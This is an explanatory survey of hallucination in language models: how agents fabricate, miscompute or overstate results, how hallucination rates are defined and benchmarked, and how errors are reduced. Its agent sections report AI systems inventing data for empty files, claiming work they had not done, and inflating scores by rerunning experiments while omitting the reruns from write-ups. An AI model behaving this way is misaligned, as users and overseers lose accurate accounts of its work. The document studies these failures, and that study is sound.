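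This kind of ambiguity matters more when the model works as an agent, repeatedly writing code, running it, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The code can run without errors and still answer a different question from the one asked. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives typical examples, such as reporting total revenue when a decision depends on revenue per customer, or selecting patients by date of visit instead of date of diagnosis. An agent's explanation may also describe trial accounts as excluded when its database query included them.

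Such errors are common. *Fail Loudly* (2026) counts "silent errors", which are plausible but wrong outputs given without warning, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. The existing agent DS-STAR, which repeatedly checks its plans against its results, made 405 of them (38%). A new agent, RADAR, in which a separate program also checks each operation against recorded evidence, made 289 (27%). RADAR also left fewer tasks unanswered, 24 compared with 84 for DS-STAR, so abstaining more often does not explain its lower error rate.

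### Invented, miscomputed and overstated results

Suppose an agent is asked to find out whether a new training method improves a model's test scores, and it reports a gain of 2 points. It may have invented the result without running the experiment. It may have run the experiment but miscomputed the gain by averaging the wrong runs. Or it may have measured the gain correctly on one small dataset, then overstated the result by concluding that the method works in general. The reported figure is the same in all three cases, so a reader may need the agent's code and logs to tell what happened.

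Agents invent data, especially when the data they need is missing. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and allowed them to stop and explain why. On the tasks with missing data, all seven generated synthetic data, differing only in whether they disclosed it. In one case, Claude 4.6 Sonnet received a sensor data file with column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3 °C, and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file.

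Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs. That doesn't show how often agents invent data in ordinary work, because Yang and colleagues designed every task as a trap, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. When they removed the explicit pressure to finish the task from the instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data just as often. The change in disclosure matters because a figure labeled as simulated is not a false claim about the world.

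Developers have seen similar behaviour outside such tests. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on agents for the Earth sciences, describes agents that reacted to a failed download by filling variables with random numbers and naming them as if they were the output of a scientific model. During early development, agents also made up other tables and cited real datasets for them. One answer put an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres" from the nearest coast, although the supplied data included no such distance. The figure was roughly right, so it was unsupported but hardly false. An agent can also invent only part of its data. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), an agent that had to read measurements off a graph captured some of the trends but skipped some data points and made up others.

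In long research reports, misreporting the evidence or the work done may be a bigger problem than inventing results outright. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and an AI judge failed 114 of the 135 resulting papers on integrity. A single violation was enough to fail, so the 114 is not a count of fabricated papers. The judge found numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 papers and false claims of completed work in 68. In only 2 had the agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the models under test, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed.

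Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run, which is closer to misreading a table than to making up data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second AI judge grade 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many as the first, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on the judge.

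Overstated results are harder to spot because every number in the report can be correct. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a method for training language models, which was compared with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope.

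Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so an agent that keeps the best of enough runs can make a useless method look good. For example, if a method's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten runs will average about 51.5. The 51.5 is a real measurement, but it isn't evidence that the method gained 1.5 points. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", which is fair to the individual statements, but a reader would still have been misled about the methods.

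An agent can also overstate its results without hiding anything. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agent's work and scored its two attempts 2 and 1 out of 6. One question was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model is suited to. The agent tested six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no signal from inside the model could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

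The failed tests were real, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented data in either paper. Five times, a subagent, a helper given work by the main agent, misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught each error. Two papers are far too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The task also required a paper and gave no option to abstain, which may have encouraged the agent to present its failure as a finding.

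Causal claims can overreach in much the same way. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a retailer set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales. If good months tend to follow good months, advertising and sales will rise together even if advertising has no effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code included a comment about this problem, but the model still ran a standard regression and reported a return of about 1,099% on advertising. The arithmetic may well be right, but the regression can't separate the effect of advertising on sales from the effect of sales on advertising.

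### What a program can check

A program can compare figures with a record, rerun calculations, or search for the traces that some kinds of fabrication leave. *From FAIR to AWARE* reports that its developers now block code that passes off random numbers as model output. This block wouldn't stop a model from writing an invented figure, such as a distance, directly in a sentence.

Misattributed numbers are harder to detect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a program that only checks whether a value appears somewhere in the agent's files accepts 87 to 95% of them. Their own checker also scores how well the words around a number identify a particular result, and compares this score with those for decoy numbers close to the reported one. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%) to the right source. But its coverage was only 23%, and the annotators could also trace most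 of the claims it did not certify. A failed check is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence that the number is wrong. A language model doing the same job recovered more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

A mechanical check can also miss omissions if the list it works from is incomplete. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had finished its experiments, and the program reported 41 out of 41 complete. But four experiments in the original plan had never run. The program had taken its list from the code that launched the experiments, and that code left out the same four.

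Deciding what a question means and how much a result supports takes judgement. Looking up a fact cannot settle whether a manager wanted total revenue or revenue per customer, or how many failed signals would justify abandoning the rest. Rules can make this judgement easier. For example, a rule that reports must list every training run lets readers see how many runs the best score was chosen from.

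AI reviewers can supply some of this judgement. One told Kirgis and colleagues' agent that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is very close to Nguyen's objection. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats. The human experts also rejected both papers, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a sound conclusion or rejected any paper they were given.

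## How hallucination rates are measured

Even after an evaluator has decided which answers are wrong, a model's hallucination rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions, gets 200 of those wrong, and abstains on the other 200. Its hallucination rate could be 20% (of all questions), 25% (of the questions it answered) or 50% (of the questions it didn't answer correctly).

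### Four rates from the same answers

Let C, W and A be the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and N the total number of questions. The table gives four rates and coverage for three imaginary models. Model X guesses fairly often, Model Y abstains more, and Model Z always abstains.

| Measure | Formula | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | C, W, A | 600, 200, 200 | 550, 50, 400 | 0, 0, 1,000 |
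| Accuracy | C/N | 60% | 55% | 0% |
| Wrong share | W/N | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Error among answers | W/(C+W) | 25% | 8.3% | Undefined (0/0) |
| Guessing among questions not answered correctly | W/(W+A) | 50% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Coverage | (C+W)/N | 80% | 60% | 0% |

The wrong share is the chance that someone who asks a question will get a false answer. Error among answers is the chance that an answer the model gives is false, so it matters most to a reader who already has a figure. The guessing rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of these on which it stated something false instead of abstaining.

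Model X is more accurate, but Model Y does better on all three error rates. The choice between them depends on how much harm a false figure would do. Someone using Model Y has to look up 400 answers elsewhere, compared with 200 for Model X, but receives 50 false answers instead of 200.

Model Z scores zero on two of the error rates but is useless, so a low rate means little unless coverage or accuracy is reported with it. Real models can show a similar pattern. In results from before October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found the lowest guessing rate (1%) in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, and because the model is so small, those were probably most of the test.

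The guessing rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model X learned the answers to 100 of the questions on which it now abstains, it would have 700 correct answers, 200 false ones and 100 abstentions. It would make as many false assertions as before, but its guessing rate would rise from 50% to 67%.

### The AA-Omniscience test

Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark tests factual recall in subjects such as business, law, health and software engineering. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version gives each model 3,000 open-ended questions, once each, without search or other tools. Its "hallucination rate" is the guessing rate, W/(W+A), except that A also includes partial answers.

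Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as correct ones. If the net score is 100 × (C − W)/N, a reader can work out accuracy from the other two figures. Write *s* for the net score divided by 100, *h* for the hallucination rate and *a* for accuracy. Wrong answers make up *h*(1 − *a*) of all questions, so

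*s* = *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = (*s* + *h*)/(1 + *h*).

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy is 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. The table shows the same calculation for other leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis reported the 59% hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the 50% rate for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

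| Model (reasoning setting) | "Hallucination rate", W/(W+A) | Accuracy | Wrong share, W/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% | 60–68%, assumed | 19–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50% | About 65% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | About 59% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | Below 50% | 2–4% |

Two of the accuracy entries are rougher than the others. Gemini 4 Argon's net score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 46, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra is an assumed value between 60% and 68%. The upper limit is the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model that Artificial Analysis lists.

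GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* confuses the two. It explains the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two figures could not add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 142%. Gemini 3 Pro actually gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

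A lower rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. Claude Opus 5.5 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Because the questions are hard and the models can't search, the rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot with web access misstates an easily found statistic.

OpenAI publishes its own "hallucination rate", with much lower values than those on AA-Omniscience. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one saved about three hours after the first, while the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of performance. On AA-Omniscience, Astra's rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%, according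 to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both tests put the newer model ahead, but their rates don't measure the same quantity.

Models have improved on AA-Omniscience since its launch in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13 and that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions, after Artificial Analysis removed some that had become too easy. Much of the progress seems to come from models abstaining more often. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, for example, accuracy rose only modestly while the guessing rate nearly halved.

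### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Few benchmarks penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but they think an abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing even in models with search, because a search sometimes fails to settle the question. They argue that if two models know the same things, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will score higher on every test graded this way. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because a model trained to abstain scores lower on all the other tests. Model X, for example, scores five points higher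 than Model Y on accuracy despite making four times as many false assertions.

The mathematics is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say, and it concerns what an ideal test-taker would do. It doesn't establish how much of real models' guessing comes from these incentives. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) also lists right-or-wrong grading as a cause of hallucination, alongside gaps in the training data and limits on what any program can compute. The autumn 2026 results suggest that the incentive is real but can be resisted. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all compete on much the same right-or-wrong tests, yet their models' guessing rates range from 4% to 59%.

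### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in a test's instructions and asking the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The penalty makes honesty the best strategy. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

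*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalties for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are 1, 3 and 9. (The September 2025 text of the paper prints 2 for the second, but 0.75/0.25 is 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.)

The table rescores the three imaginary models.

| Target *t* | Penalty | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
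| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 600 | 550 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 600 − 3 × 200 = 0 | 550 − 3 × 50 = 400 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1,200 | 100 | 0 |

At a target of 0.75, Model X does no better than a model that always abstains. Model Y outscores Model X once the target exceeds 0.25, and the penalty at 0.25 is only a third of a point.

This rescoring is a little unfair to Model X, because it keeps the same answers under every target. If a model were told the penalty, it could abstain more. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the target, whereas most earlier work applied penalties without announcing them. When the target is stated, a model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be, so one model can be the best at every target, and an evaluator can check whether its error rate falls as the target rises.

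The scheme only works if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. But Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 often picked the right value for economic facts it said it did not know. Such a model would abstain on many questions it should answer. Developers could presumably train models to make better estimates, though, and a test with stated targets would reward doing so.

A more serious problem for figures is that every error receives the same penalty. At a target of 0.75, answers of 5.6% and 57% both lose 3 points when the reference value is 5.7%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories do not capture the size of an error or the many ways of expressing doubt. They also accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the task and the user. An evaluator who tests only growth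 rates could still scale the penalty with the size of the error.

There is also disagreement about which tests should change. Kalai and colleagues would add confidence targets to mainstream tests, including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. In its launch article for AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that grading without penalties encourages guessing, but argues that attempts that might fail are useful in coding. Artificial Analysis has the better argument where a programmer can run the code and see it fail, but a reader given a false growth rate gets no such warning.

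Adoption since then has been partial. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, where accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the guessing rate for 5%. The target implied by these weights differs between models. Model X would gain from one more guess only if it were at least 77% likely to be right, while Model Y would need only 56%. Model Z, which knows none of the answers, would still receive the full 5% by never guessing.

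Some newer tests penalize hallucination without rewarding abstention. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives a task zero on its main measure if the submission contains a material hallucination. Abandoning the task also scores zero, so a model can't score lower by submitting uncertain work than by abstaining.

### Tests of numerical claims

AA-Omniscience covers facts of all kinds. Most tests that focus on figures give the model data and check how it uses them, and few report wrong answers and abstentions separately.

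AA-AnalystAgent, also from Artificial Analysis, is one of the benchmarks closest to everyday work with statistics. It has 80 quantitative questions on material such as trade statistics, health spending reports and financial models. An agent gets a folder of spreadsheets and documents, writes and runs Python code, and submits a single value. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes an example in which the model has to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

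Each model attempts every question five times, and a question counts only if all five answers are right. Artificial Analysis reasons that an analyst is useful only if nobody has to recheck the answers. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra got all five right on 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%). Its accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5%, if it failed every time on the other 30 questions, and 92.5%, if it failed only once on each. Some of those failures could be abstentions, so the score doesn't show how often the model made false claims. With only 80 questions, chance could move the result by about ten points in either direction.

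GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests whether a model can combine evidence from long professional documents, including their tables, charts and footnotes. It has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, about 13 per task, and a task earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%.

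These scores make models look less accurate than they are. If a model met each criterion independently with 92% probability, it would meet all 13 about a third of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real failures probably cluster in difficult tasks. A missed criterion may also be an omission, which is a fault in the answer but not a false assertion.

In other tests, models give short answers about a single table, as in TableBench, or recall figures from memory, as in the multiple-choice questions of Qian and colleagues. Another kind of test provides a numerical claim and some evidence, and the model must determine whether the claim is true, the task for which Abdallah and colleagues built their program. A program can be good at checking other people's figures and still produce false ones, so a high score on claim checking does not measure how often a model makes such errors itself.

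### Errors in the measurement itself

A simple program can grade a numerical answer if the question fixes the unit and precision. Most tests also use a language model as a grader, because a correct answer can take many forms. These graders make mistakes. When Artificial Analysis upgraded its graders in August 2026, scores rose slightly. It attributed the rise to more robust grading (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which suggests that the old graders had marked some correct answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a grader marks a confident but wrong guess as correct.

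In AA-AnalystAgent, a program automatically passes any answer that equals the reference value in the right unit and at the requested precision, even if the model grader rejects it. The program never fails an answer, so a wrong figure that the grader accepts still counts as correct.

Grading errors matter more as models get better. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and abstains on the other 50. If the grader marks 2% of the correct answers as wrong, the evaluator will count 19 false assertions. The measured wrong share will be only 1.9%, but the measured guessing rate will be 19/(19 + 50), or 28%, when both should be zero.

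Wrong reference answers have the same effect. Audits of MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test, have found errors in a noticeable share of its questions. A language-model agent wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience, which makes a large test affordable but adds another source of mistakes. People wrote the reference answers for AA-AnalystAgent, and Artificial Analysis checked them separately. Even a careful answer can go out of date, as the revisions to Philippine growth figures show. If 2% of a test's reference answers are faulty, the test can't distinguish a model that never errs from one that errs occasionally until somebody examines the apparent errors one by one. That problem has to be solved before asking how many error-free trials would support a claim that the error rate is zero.

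Ambiguous questions produce another kind of false alarm. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or answer reveals the mistake. In statistics, "spending in 2024" could refer to a calendar year or a fiscal year. A good analyst would state which, but AA-AnalystAgent's instructions require models to submit only the value. If a question didn't specify the type of year, a model that chose the unintended one couldn't make its answer true by stating which it used.

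If test questions and their answers appear in the training data, a model can recall them, and its error rate will look lower than it would on fresh questions. Test makers can detect this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the two sets. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience had a correlation of 0.991, and that public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. Widespread memorization of the public questions would have raised the public scores, so leakage doesn't seem to have distorted this test much as of October 2026. However, outsiders can't check private reference answers for mistakes.

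The hallucination rate for long answers depends on whether the evaluator counts whole responses or single claims. Kalai and colleagues count a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they note that it would be natural to consider degrees. By that rule, a report with 50 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, has about a 39% chance of counting as an error. If the evaluator counts single claims, the same report has an expected error rate of 1%. Both figures are correct, so a developer can make a model look more accurate by reporting the rate per claim.

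Counting single claims also requires splitting the text into claims, which can lose information. "Growth rose from 5.5% to 5.7% because of higher public spending" contains two figures that a program can check and a causal claim that it can't. If the splitter keeps only the figures and they are correct, the sentence counts as correct even if the causal claim is false. A model can also lower its error rate per claim by padding a report with safe statements, such as the name of the country's capital.

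The hallucination check in Harvey LAB-AA avoids the padding problem by counting falsehoods per task. One model lists suspected contradictions, invented quotations and claims with no basis in the case documents, and a second model reviews each one and can dismiss it. The second model leans towards dismissal, so the count probably misses some real errors. Artificial Analysis also separates material from minor hallucinations, which the claim-by-claim rate does not. In a budget report, for example, a wrong growth rate matters more than a wrong page number in a footnote.

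## Reducing, bounding and eliminating hallucination

Suppose three companies sell software that answers questions about official growth rates. The first found in tests that its product's false answers fell from 5% to 0.1%. The second has proved that, on average, at most 1% of its product's answers will contain a false claim, as long as new questions resemble the ones used to set up the system. The third company's product copies the figure from a stored table or displays nothing, so it can't show a number that differs from the table.

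The fall to 0.1% is a reduction, meaning a defined failure became less frequent in some test. The proof gives a bound, which is a ceiling on the failure rate under stated assumptions. The copying program achieves elimination, meaning a defined failure is impossible within a stated scope. Here the failure is an unfaithful assertion and the scope is the figures in the table, so the program still copies any misprints in the table.

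### Why a very low rate differs from zero

If each new model cuts the error rate by 60%, four generations reduce it from 5% to 0.13%, but no number of generations reduces it to zero. The remaining errors could be anywhere, so a reader still has to check every figure or accept the risk. With the copying program, once someone has checked the table and the program, nobody has to compare each displayed figure with the table.

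The difference matters most when a report contains many claims. The table gives the chance that at least one claim is false, assuming errors are independent.

| Claims in the report | 5% error per claim | 0.1% error per claim | Error impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0% |

Even rare errors matter when each one is costly. If a wrong drug dose costs a hospital $1 million on average, an error rate of 0.1% costs an average of $1,000 per question, which is probably more than paying a pharmacist to look up each dose.

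A low average hallucination rate also doesn't guarantee a low rate on adversarial questions. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* defines hallucination risk as the probability that a model hallucinates on a question drawn at random from some distribution, but an attacker can choose which questions to ask. If a model always hallucinates on one particular question out of 1,000 equally likely ones, its risk is 0.1%, but someone who finds that question can make it hallucinate every time.

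For a single question with little at stake, an error rate of 0.1% is as good as zero. A model with that error rate across all of economics would also be more useful to most people than a flawless program that covers only one table.

### How far developers have lowered the rate

OpenAI's recent results mostly compare error rates with those of earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on that August's update, GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% below that of GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. One set resembled fact-heavy conversations, another came from conversations that users had flagged for errors, and the third covered medicine, law and finance. According to Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations*, GPT-5.5 Instant had made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. If the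 tests were comparable, the two reductions together would remove about four-fifths of the errors on high-stakes prompts, but they may not be comparable because OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice between them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on user-flagged conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

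The absolute error rates that OpenAI has published depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a 2025 chart, shows that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. In OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.2, which Aigazine summarized, GPT-5 Thinking's rates were 1.1% and 7.3% respectively. The model was nominally the same, so the prompts or the grading had presumably changed. A fall from 5% to 0.1% therefore means little unless both numbers come from the same test.

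GPT-5.2 Thinking itself got 0.8% of claims wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained a major error, because one response makes many claims.

### Training models to abstain

To train a model to abstain, developers can ask it the same questions repeatedly, find the ones it tends to get wrong, and reward "I don't know" on those during post-training. This can greatly reduce guessing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about obscure facts and measured their guessing rates, as AA-Omniscience does. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini guessed 98 to 99% of the time, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano guessed 3 to 4% of the time. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%.

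Abstention reduces coverage. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that some newer models answered fewer questions correctly than their predecessors, and suggests that they probably knew the facts but declined to state them. Later generations partly reversed the drop.

An instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training, but the effect depends on how well the model follows instructions. On Hintsanen's 100 questions without supporting text, GPT-4o always abstained when told to, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo still answered 38.

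Abstention also does not prevent errors when the input gives no sign that the answer is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that instructions to abstain fail for small models when the supplied text is fluent but misleading. It contrasts this with earlier work in which irrelevant text sometimes made models abstain more. A plausible explanation is that misleading text seems to contain an answer and irrelevant text does not.

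A model may also accept a claim that it can identify as false. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that routine task wording suppresses corrections. One of its test requests is for an explanation of a model's parameter count for a graduation thesis, in about 50 words of LaTeX and without extra explanations. Similarly, a model asked for two sentences on why the Philippine economy grew by 6% in 2024 might write them without correcting the figure, even if it would give 5.7% when asked directly for the growth rate.

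### Retrieval

With retrieval, the model doesn't have to recall a figure from memory, which helps most with obscure facts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, asked models for biographies of little-known people. With the person's Wikipedia page supplied, the small open model Qwen3-4B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

Models still add to or distort the text they receive. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reported that in August 2025, leading models invented details in about 0.8 to 4.9% of their summaries of short articles. Questions about a collection of documents are harder. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 such answers contained a hallucination. Google's NotebookLM, which gives explicit citations, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of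 10 for Gemini, but these samples are too small to rank the tools reliably.

Errors also build up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that deletions accounted for 22 to 27% of the damage done by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Most of the rest was altered content, which is worse in a table of statistics because readers are more likely to notice a missing row than a changed digit.

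A separate problem arises when the supplied text disagrees with what the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about topics such as drug doses, sports records and dates. The models answered each question without a document, then with one, then with altered versions of it. In some versions, the researchers had multiplied the correct figure by a factor from 0.1 to 10.

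In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to match the supplied document when the document gave 30 mg, and also when it gave 45 mg. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. This fits the general pattern that models repeated slightly altered values more often than absurd ones, which is a problem for figures such as growth rates, where a wrong value usually looks reasonable.

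It was fairly rare for the models to keep a wrong answer from memory when the document was right. GPT-4o and Claude Opus each did so 4% of the time. They made the opposite error much more often. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Sometimes the answer matched neither the model's memory nor the document. For an event in 1976, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory, but answered 1977 when the document gave 1987.

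FaithEval, another test from the same period, has 4,992 questions with three kinds of flawed context (*aiXamine*, 2025). If the text lacks the answer, the model should reply "unknown", and if the text contradicts itself, the model should report the conflict. If the text states something false, the model should still follow it, an answer *ClashEval* would mark wrong. FaithEval measures unfaithful assertions and *ClashEval* measures false ones, so training a model to do better on one test could make it worse on the other.

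Newer models differ in how they respond when a note contradicts a calculation. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a word problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and their total is 623. The researchers then added a note that the dataset records Alex's weight as 497. In ten attempts each, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its total to 622 every time, GPT-5.5 nine times and Claude Opus 4.7 three times. All three models detected the inconsistency. The problem doesn't specify whether the note or the calculation has priority, so it is hard to call either total a hallucination.

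Models seem least likely to follow supplied text on the facts for which users need it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) finds that supplied text changes models' answers least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Revised statistics are a clear example, since the training text may contain several official values for the same quarter.

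### Calculation by a program

When a model runs a calculation in code, the arithmetic no longer depends on token probabilities. A program that divides the rise in GDP by the earlier year's GDP returns the same correct quotient every time. Displaying that quotient directly from the software eliminates one narrow failure, in which the growth rate does not follow from the two numbers used. If the model instead retypes the result in a sentence, it can still make a copying error. Similarly, a database query returns either the stored value or nothing.

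The model must still choose the numbers and formula. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that building a valuation workbook starts with finding the relevant figures and working out how they fit together. Current models and Python rarely make mistakes in division, so choosing the wrong numbers or formula probably explains most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on AA-AnalystAgent.

### Repeated sampling and second models

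If a model has only a vague idea of a figure, its answers will vary when somebody asks it again. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, explain how to measure this with semantic entropy. The software collects several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning. If a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of the answers falls in group *k*, then

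*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub>.

Suppose seven of ten answers give Philippine growth as 5.7% and three as 6%. Then *H* is about 0.61, and the system might abstain or look up the figure. If all ten agree, *H* is zero.

But *H* is also zero if all ten answers are 6%. Pesaranghader and Li point out that entropy fails completely when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. They suggest also measuring calibration, which means grouping past answers by the model's confidence and comparing each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. If answers given with 92% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the model is overconfident. This requires answers that somebody has already checked, and it can't identify which new answers are wrong.

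Combining methods helps when they miss different errors. Hintsanen combined an instruction to abstain with a gate based partly on repeated sampling. On 50 questions, the hallucination rates of three older models fell from 30–50% to 0–4%. However, the combination kept the needless abstentions that the instruction caused.

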